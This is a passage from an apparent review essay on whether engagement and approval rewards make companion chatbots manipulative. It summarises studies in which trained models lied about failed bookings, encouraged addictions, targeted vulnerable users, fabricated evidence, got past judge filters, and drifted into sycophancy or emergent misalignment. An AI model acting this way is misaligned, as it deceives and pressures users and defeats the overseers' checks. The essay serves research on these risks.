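Another Meta team did include user reactions in the reward, and saw the effect of the ending bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn heart reactions, which users left on only about 0.1% of messages. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the predicted chance of a heart a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the highest heart weight raised heart reactions by 28%. Among the most common uses, role-play, relationship support and casual companionship had the largest gains.

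The assistant also started saying goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the untreated model, 2.0% at the middle setting and 2.8% at the strongest. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as before. In one sample reply, a heart-trained version answered a user's greeting by thanking them for a nice chat and wishing them a wonderful day. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, so saying goodbye was an easy way for the model to get more hearts.

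This is the reverse of the goodnight problem at Chai, where a reply scored zero if the user left after it. Training on continuation could teach a model to resist farewells, while training on hearts could teach it to say them too early. The effect of engagement training on goodbyes therefore depends on which signal is used. Meta's characters learned partly from examples ranked by both continuation and thumbs-up, and the biases of the two signals may have partly cancelled out. Nie and colleagues don't report how they weighted the signals or how the characters handled goodbyes.

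### How chats can shape style without a reward for it

Even with a sound reward, the choice of training chats can bias a model. Developers often focus training on the prompts where the model does worst, commonly by picking those with the lowest average reward scores. The team found that this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

The loss function trains the model to compare two replies within one conversation, so scores from different conversations need not be comparable. Longer conversations got lower scores, and role-play and romance presumably tend to run long. An engineer who selected low-scoring prompts as the difficult ones would therefore have favored role-play and romance.

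Nie and colleagues instead chose prompts where the scores of several replies to the same message varied most. The model has little to learn from comparing four replies that all score 1, but it can learn more from replies that score −3, 0, 2 and 5, because some are much better than others. The team caught this problem, so it isn't evidence that Meta's characters became more romantic. But a company that used the simpler method could unintentionally shift its training towards romance.

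The second route is the conversation history, which the team suspected was an overlooked source of habits such as excessive emoji use. Developers often blame the reward model for these habits. To test this, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot picked up the habit of using emojis from earlier messages in the chats, because language models strongly imitate the style of preceding text. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because imitation explains why a reply contains emojis but not why their number more than doubled during training. Perhaps the replies with emojis also had warmer wording, which the reward model could detect and did reward, so emoji use increased too. The experiment rules out a direct reward for emojis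 but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Hiding emojis from the reward model did not stop them from spreading. If emotional pressure behaved the same way, developers would have to look for guilt trips in the chats they use as prompts, as well as remove them from the reward. Meta does clean its prompts of unwanted style. But it also has a reason to keep using chats with its latest model, even though the model's newest habits appear there. Reinforcement learning on prompts from those chats gave 10.6% more depth than training on older ones.

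### Would Meta have noticed a clingy character?

Nie and colleagues argue that the process corrects itself because the team notices when a version gets worse on some measure, and later versions recover. The false refusal rate on internal chats supports this. It rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell steadily to 16.8% by version 10.

The paper's account of emojis is less convincing. It describes a surge in versions 11 and 12 that was later brought under control, and gives a change of 238.5%. The appendix shows no such surge. In those versions, 15.9% and 16.7% of replies contained emojis, down from 27.8% in version 1, and the appendix gives no later figures. The 238.5% matches the increase in a different row, replies containing lists, which rose from 3.9% in version 2 to 13.2% in version 15, the last version.

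A team can only correct what it measures. The metrics in the paper's main text and appendices cover refusals, length, lists, emojis, sentiment, preachiness, cooperation, broken instructions, stock phrases, walls of text, language matching and general ability. None covers manipulation, emotional dependence or how a character responds when a user wants to leave.

A character might, for example, reply to a user who has to go with "Nooo, stay! You're the best part of my day!" The reply is short, positive, cooperative and free of preaching. It breaks no instruction if the character's description doesn't mention goodbyes, and it increases engagement depth if the user sends three more messages. On Meta's published measures, a model that wrote such replies more often could look like an improvement.

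Meta also used automatic safety classifiers and had testers attack each model before release. Those checks may well catch threats or sexual coercion, but Nie and colleagues publish no results from them, so readers cannot tell whether they covered gentler pressure. The missing metrics are also not evidence that the characters became clingy.

The team could have measured clinginess with its existing methods. It already compared how often features such as emojis appeared in chosen and rejected replies, and used language models to judge tone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, includes instructions for a judge that could partly measure clinginess. The judge checks for "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, guilt over a user's absence ("I thought you forgot about me"), and phrases that present the assistant as always available. By that standard, a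 friendly farewell can contain a hook. Meta's heart-trained assistant, for example, repeatedly said goodbye by promising to be there if the user needed anything.

No detailed public critique of CharacterFlywheel seems to have appeared. The closest criticism is a general one in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots as a source of mental health support. It calls attachment a predictable result of optimising for warmth and continued engagement, and argues that companies should answer for foreseeable effects, even unintended ones. Nie and colleagues knew that AI companions could cause harm, since their review of related work cites a taxonomy of their harmful behaviour.

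In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that its platform put children at risk of sexual exploitation, as Fortune (2026) reported. In an August 2026 update to its launch announcement, Meta (2024) said that people could no longer create characters in AI Studio or edit existing ones. Existing characters remain active and are moving to newer models. If the move changes the lighthouse keeper's temper, his creator can no longer edit his description to correct it.

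## Does training a model to win user approval teach it to manipulate?

In simulations, training a model to win user approval can teach it to manipulate. Chai and Meta published no measurements of manipulation, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments that rewarded models for pleasing or persuading simulated people. The models lied, encouraged addictions and invented evidence when those tactics earned a higher reward. However, the researchers didn't train companion models or report that any model became possessive or pleaded with users to stay.

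### Learning from simulated thumbs

The founding experiment is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They were looking for feedback gaming, in which a model wins positive feedback by manipulation or deception instead of by serving the user. They built four settings where this might happen:

- **Therapy:** a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drinking, to a therapy chatbot.
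- **Booking:** a user asks for a flight, hotel, table or ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** a user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and may then do it.
- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals their political views.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round of training, it talked to a fresh batch of simulated users. Another copy of the same model played these users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. KTO suits this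 data because it doesn't need two competing replies to the same message, and users who leave a thumbs-up have usually seen only one.

The updated chatbot then generated the next batch of conversations, so every round used new weights. Chai's researchers hoped to build this full loop in 2023.

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful habits in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery considered selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to hide it. In the booking setting, it claimed failed bookings had gone through or tried to talk users out of the trip. It left the risks out of its advice and agreed with even extreme political opinions.

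KTO trains a model only on replies the model itself produces, so Williams and colleagues were surprised that it overcame the safety training so quickly. They suggest that some of the early, harmless replies were slightly more indulgent than others and earned slightly better ratings, so training reinforced the indulgence. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

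The team designed the feedback to be gameable. Simulated therapy users liked replies that supported their temptations, and simulated users who took a risk in the advice setting always enjoyed it. The experiment therefore shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but it doesn't measure how often real people give it.

### Why two users in a hundred are enough

Most people in therapy would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users, whose profiles described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, gave gameable feedback. The rest, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly.

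Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot encourages everyone, the average rating changes by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.86.

Training would remove that habit, because encouraging everyone raises the average only if more than 57% of users are gameable. But if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart and encourages only the gameable users, the average rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. This gain is tiny, but it stays positive however small the gameable minority is. Whether training produces this behavior depends on how often such users appear in the data.

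So a lot depends on whether the chatbot can recognise gameable users, and it needed little information to do so. In one version, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

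In the main experiment, the profile appeared in the chatbot's context under the heading "AI Memory". A companion with a real memory feature would typically store far more about its user than a favourite colour.

### Persuading shoppers, voters and jurors

Later researchers tried rewards other than a rating. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people chose between them. The simplest training method, rejection sampling, taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

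The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's in 55.9% of comparisons.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
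| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but most became less truthful. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm under two training methods, and harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most increases were small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For example, it lists a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the 6.3% gain had only a 5.7% rise in deception.

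The result also depends on how the audience is simulated. In the main experiment, the simulated people had biographies. When El and Zou replaced these with demographic profiles, with details such as age, education and income, harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased every time, but encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly on average.

A prosecutor has a harder job than a salesman, because the juror may already disagree. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to win convictions in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror. After each turn, the juror reported a belief between 0 and 1 that the defendant should be convicted. Apart from a small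 bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start and μ₃ the belief after the third turn. If a stubborn juror moves from 0.10 to 0.96, the prosecutor earns 0.86, whether it used sound reasoning or an invented witness.

The prosecutors became much more persuasive. With stubborn jurors, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The prosecutors also fabricated more than six claims per case, up from about one. The number of different misaligned tactics per case rose by more than a quarter.

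Two features of the training contributed to this. The first was that the reward depended only on the outcome. Wei and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with persuasion included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror's beliefs, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could favour whichever tactics were easiest for the model to discover.

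The other was the jurors' resistance. The 4-billion-parameter model gave false information in 73% of cases after training against neutral jurors, who started at 0.5, and in nearly all cases after training against stubborn jurors, who started at 0.1.

Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the models whether invented claims were true, the models accepted more of them as training went on, and more still while playing the prosecutor. A companion model might likewise learn to exaggerate without any internal sign of lying, which would make the exaggeration harder to detect.

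### Which safeguards held up

A developer's obvious first safeguard is to keep training the model on examples of safe behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried this with two publicly available safety datasets. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

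In the booking setting, the team explicitly told the judge that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deception. The judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to go. Users might never notice this steering, whereas they would soon discover a false confirmation.

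Wei and colleagues compared a wider range of safeguards on their prosecutors:

- **Instructions:** a prompt that defined the permitted and forbidden tactics reduced misaligned tactics at first, by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. The effect faded once reinforcement learning began. Some models correctly identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and then used them anyway.
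- **Clean demonstrations:** fine-tuning on 614 examples of honest persuasion worked better at the start, but also wore off under a reward that counted only the outcome.
- **Fabrication training:** models that practised spotting invented evidence became almost perfect at it and used about as many misaligned tactics as before.
- **Penalties:** subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic reduced their use by more than half.

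The penalties were large. A prosecutor that both fabricated evidence and improperly pressured the juror lost 0.6, when the most it could gain from a stubborn juror was 0.9.

The best results came from combining penalties and instructions with clean demonstrations written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. This combination reduced misaligned tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger, while persuasion still improved by 31% and 49%. Training on the outcome alone had improved persuasion by roughly 75% and 130%, so the safeguards removed much of the possible gain. A company whose revenue depended on persuasion would have a reason to reduce the penalties.

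The same Qwen model played the juror, decided on the penalties and judged the final results, so some of the improvement could come from tactics that this judge fails to detect, much as the booking chatbot got past its filter. The penalties also worked better against pressure than against distortion of the facts. This is mildly encouraging for companions, where pressure is the main concern, provided that the developer penalises it.

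### Does the dishonesty spread?

If a model learns to lie about bookings, the habit should count as a change in persona only if it also appears in situations that the training didn't cover.

There is some evidence that training a model to win user approval teaches it to manipulate. Williams and colleagues tested each of their trained chatbots in the settings used to train the others, and found that the one trained on risky advice also lied consistently about bookings. Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutor models on new tasks, selling house viewings and giving nutrition advice, and found more fabrications there too. But all of these settings rewarded similar behaviour, so the models may have learned something like "tell people what gets the result" without changing in other ways.

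Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested for deception further from the training setting. They simulated therapy conversations between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two kinds of user, benign and biased. Biased users brought unhealthy thoughts, such as an alcoholic's wish to start drinking again. At the end, the simulated users rated the replies. The team either fine-tuned the model on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations or used KTO with the highest-rated and lowest-rated 10,000. They then tested it on standard questions about deception unrelated to therapy.

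The fine-tuned model was deceptive on 27.9% of the questions when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were, 33.5% when 50% were, and 36.5% when all were. The result at 10%, which Hu and colleagues emphasise, is weak evidence. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase is around five answers, and about two-thirds of it disappeared when the share of biased users doubled. The increase when all users were biased is stronger evidence, at about fifteen answers.

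A second test measured whether the model would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When 5% of users were biased, its honesty score fell from 47.8 to 44.9 after fine-tuning and from 48.0 to 41.4 after KTO. So feedback from therapy conversations can apparently make a model somewhat less honest in other contexts. Hu and colleagues did not measure warmth, neediness or any other trait that users would recognise as part of a companion's character.

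### How OpenAI missed a sycophantic update

The main real-world case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI tests its models far more than most companion makers do, yet according to its post-mortem, almost all of its checks on the update gave the wrong result.

Besides the thumbs reward, the update included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the combined model did well in OpenAI's automated behaviour tests, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a chatbot that was overly agreeable with ordinary users.

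The trial users liked the model, and the only warning came from some expert testers, who thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results than to the testers' impressions and launched the model. After two days of monitoring, it concluded that this had been a mistake and started to withdraw the update. It has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

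The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will score well on that measure whether or not it manipulates users to get them.

Dedicated tests for sycophancy might also have missed it. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative chatbots through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. One of these benchmarks checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, which is very different from encouraging a gambler. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved some chatbots' benchmark scores, but those chatbots remained just as harmful in the therapy setting.

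The GPT-4o episode shows that a deployed model can drift towards flattery after a company adds a reward for user approval. It doesn't show how much that reward contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without it, and called its account an early assessment. The kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found may be one reason memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI doesn't mention looking for this.

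### Are real users as easy to game?

Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, or at least more predictable. They can't find out after the conversation that, for example, a hotel has no record of their booking. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the harm from training on their feedback.

El and Zou tested one of their models, the trained Llama, on people. Participants chose its product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers, so the gain in persuasion carried over to humans. But participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. The test didn't measure how they would react after buying a misdescribed product, such as a smartwatch case described as silicone but made of something else.

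Companion users may have less chance than shoppers to correct their model, because they have no obvious way to check a companion's claim that it was lonely all day, whereas a shopper can inspect the watch case.

Data from real conversations suggests that some people reward replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, potential distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are presumably closer to what people discuss with a companion model.

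In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted what they had done. People who had sent others messages written by Claude sometimes said "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that later regret.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model given Anthropic-style training to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the reply with more potential for harm higher, so replacing raw thumbs ratings with a more careful reward doesn't fully solve the problem. But the link between high ratings and potential for harm is only a correlation. Someone who agrees with everything Claude writes may both give more thumbs-up and rely on it too much, without either causing the other.

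The share of users who need to be gameable is also small. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions, which is well below 2%, and a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily give gameable feedback. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. One in 300 of them would be more than 1.6 million.

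Williams and colleagues also suggest a link to real deaths. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai, and they think Chai's engagement training could have contributed. This is speculation, and Chai's 2023 system differed from their experiment because it neither retrained the chatbot nor relied mainly on users' approval.

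### Approval and time spent

A company that makes companion models may care more about whether users come back than whether they like a reply. Approval and return visits are related, but not closely enough to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

Before training an assistant to earn heart reactions, Han and colleagues at Meta compared new users' first-day feedback with whether they were still active in the second week, adjusting for differences such as how many messages they had sent. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If 30% of users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds would bring that to about 32%. But happy users may simply be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

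The link was weaker still at Chai, where rewarding four-star ratings didn't clearly lengthen conversations.

Training on user approval could even make a companion less clingy. Meta's assistant, for example, said goodbye too often after it was trained to win heart reactions. A user might give "Please don't go" a thumbs-down but still reply to it.

The experiments also cover much shorter interactions than people have with companion models. Williams and colleagues mostly rewarded their chatbots over one or two replies. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. Their chatbots could not have learned a strategy whose reward comes much later, such as making a user feel guilty tonight so that she returns tomorrow.

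One of their examples does look like an attempt to keep a user. The team asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered a man who was struggling with drug addiction. The chatbot wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy, and then encouraged him to relapse. But the prompt had instructed it to keep explaining its motives until it reached the deepest one, and its training had not rewarded return visits, so it may have written a plausible reason for behaviour it had learned for other reasons. Williams and colleagues call this kind of reasoning motivated, and warn against reading it as an accurate account of how the model works.

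### From flattery to coercion

Users reward flattery because they enjoy it. Guilt and threats are unpleasant, so a companion would learn to use them only if its reward depended on what users did next, regardless of how they felt.

The prosecutor experiment comes closest to this, because its reward depended on the juror's final belief and not on whether the juror liked the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues also counted seven coercive tactics, including threats, social punishment and encouraging dependence, that would suit a coercive companion. What they call belief coercion grew most, and their example of it is "I urge you to update your belief". That is pushy, but much less coercive than a companion threatening suicide when its user wants to break up.

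The prosecutor also had no relationship to exploit, since it met each juror only once, for three turns. A companion has a shared history with its user and can claim to be hurt, so it can apply emotional pressure more easily, and the pressure is more likely to work. Unlike the jurors, though, a user who dislikes the pressure can leave by deleting the app.

Models trained against stubborn jurors fabricated more than models trained against open-minded ones, which may be the finding most relevant to companions. A user who has already said goodnight is resisting in much the same way, and rewarding a companion for further messages would reward it for overcoming that resistance. None of the experiments described here tested this, but researchers could do so with existing methods by replacing the juror with a simulated user who is trying to leave and rewarding the model for each extra message.

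## Why can narrow training data change a model's whole character?

The best evidence that learning one bad habit can change a model's whole character is emergent misalignment in models that learned to write insecure code.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. For example, it argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice.

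To check whether the flaws are responsible, researchers train another copy of the model on secure code. Costa and Vicente repeated this comparison in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), using the same data and eight open-ended questions. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). GPT-4o fell from 93 to 68 after training on insecure code, but scored 96 after secure code. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 after insecure code, but scored 94 after secure code. Two Qwen models lost some alignment even after secure code, though they lost much more after insecure code.

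An affected model may still answer most questions normally. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that these rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off scores. They tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Some models seem unaffected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study in which training on insecure code had no such effect on the open model Qwen3-32B.

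Training data other than bad code can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money.

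Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training.

Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. The team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. They never gave the model an example of bad advice, but it became misaligned well beyond the topics it was trained on. An engagement reward is also just a score, although the worse reply wouldn't always score higher.

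### Finding a persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside GPT-4o. A model's activity at each word is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this activity as a sum of a few simpler parts:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the model's activity, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features but used only 64 for any one word, so researchers could hope to work out what each feature represented.

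The team then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average strength had changed.
2. They picked out 1,000 features whose strength had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity: h′ = h + αd. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it.
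4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment and looked at the texts that activated them.

The most powerful feature was one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. The reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes included a name for its new role, such as "bad boy persona".

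The toxic persona feature seems to cover nastiness in general, not just the behaviour of a coercive companion. The team's summary of its subject matter, "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", sounds like such a companion, but the printed examples include wartime boasting and sexist slogans. Nobody has reported a comparable search for a possessive-partner feature.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models, with similar results. Harmful training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's rules. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than any of the fine-tuning had. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role instead cut misaligned answers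 from 23% to under 2%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the team tested them.

This supports an explanation that starts with pretraining, when a model learns to write as many kinds of character. A character who would sabotage someone's code would probably give harmful advice too. Fine-tuning on sabotage makes the model more likely to write as such a character, and so to show that character's other traits. Costa and Vicente describe a fuller version of this idea, the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026.

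### An illustration: who would write this reply?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this explanation works. Suppose that training updates the model as if each reply were evidence about who is speaking. At the start, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the speaker is a decent assistant rather than a villain. A villain deliberately gets half of his replies badly wrong, while a decent assistant gets one in a hundred badly wrong by accident. A villain is therefore 50 times as likely to give a badly wrong reply, so three such replies multiply the odds of a villain by 50³, or 125,000. The odds are now 12.5 to 1 that the speaker is a villain.

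Good replies are evidence against the villain. The villain writes one half the time and the assistant 99% of the time, so each good reply roughly halves the odds of a villain. In a long mixed dataset, the evidence from good and bad replies balances when about 15% of the replies are bad. With a smaller share, the evidence eventually favors the decent assistant.

The vampire in the earlier example is described as jealous, so a decent assistant playing the part would write a possessive reply almost as readily as a villain would. That reply is therefore only weak evidence about the speaker's own character. But the study partner is described as easygoing, which doesn't explain a reply like "You owe me that", so this reply is strong evidence that the speaker isn't decent.

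### Stories about villains were not enough

If misaligned personas come from human writing, training on human writing about villains might bring out those personas. Vetter and colleagues tested this. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and many of the pages they found were about villains, domination and coercive control.

They then turned pages for three of the features into training examples. One language model wrote a user's question to fit each page, and another removed web clutter from the pages but kept their original content and tone. Fine-tuning on these examples mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

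The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers that were only inspired by the same pages. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and stayed mostly coherent. The rate was only 4.0% with similar pairs inspired by random web pages, so the dark subject matter contributed a good deal.

This could be because the new pairs were in the question-and-answer form that chat models expect, or because a model had written their wording, and the comparison can't separate the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. A web essay about a tyrant wouldn't do this well, because it doesn't read like something an assistant would say to a user.

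Wang and colleagues also found little misalignment after training on human-written data. They trained GPT-4o on people's faulty maths solutions and insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers only when it had also become incoherent. The toxic persona feature barely activated. But most people who make maths mistakes don't intend harm, and neither study used thousands of coherent, malicious replies that people had written directly to a user. Human writing may therefore still be able to cause the effect.

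### Explanations without a villain

A model might also become worse at keeping the characters it plays distinct, which Costa and Vicente call persona-model collapse. They told models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 ten times as each character.

After training on insecure code, the characters became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The characters also answered repeated questions less consistently. The team's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% across four models, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the instability.

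The researchers then looked inside one of the Qwen models while it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions its activity varied in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. If four directions vary equally, the ratio is 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the variation and the others for 1% each, the ratio is about 1.06. In the model's last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code, and about 7 percentage points of that drop did not occur with secure code. Averaged over all the layers, the difference between the two was only half a point. Since this was one model with one training run for each dataset, it is early evidence for the idea.

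The questionnaire results are a better reason to doubt that the models simply became villains. An ordinary model playing a toxic character rates care and fairness low, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they weren't playing a character.

Persona-model collapse would matter to companion makers because one model often plays thousands of characters. A shy librarian and a cheerful pirate could both become cruder and less predictable, even if neither became cruel. Users could reasonably complain that their companion was no longer the same character.

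Another explanation does not assume that the model adopts a villainous character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), as Costa and Vicente summarise it, found that harmful answers can be predicted from how far a question lies from the training examples in the original model's internal representations. Telling a model to be evil produced a different pattern. If this is right, a companion model that learned to plead with users at bedtime might be more likely to change in other emotional conversations than when giving recipes.

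*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before, contributes to emergent misalignment. Forgotten safety training can't fully explain the effect, though, because Wang and colleagues saw it in a model that had never had safety training.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

Narrow training data can change a model's whole character without containing anything harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

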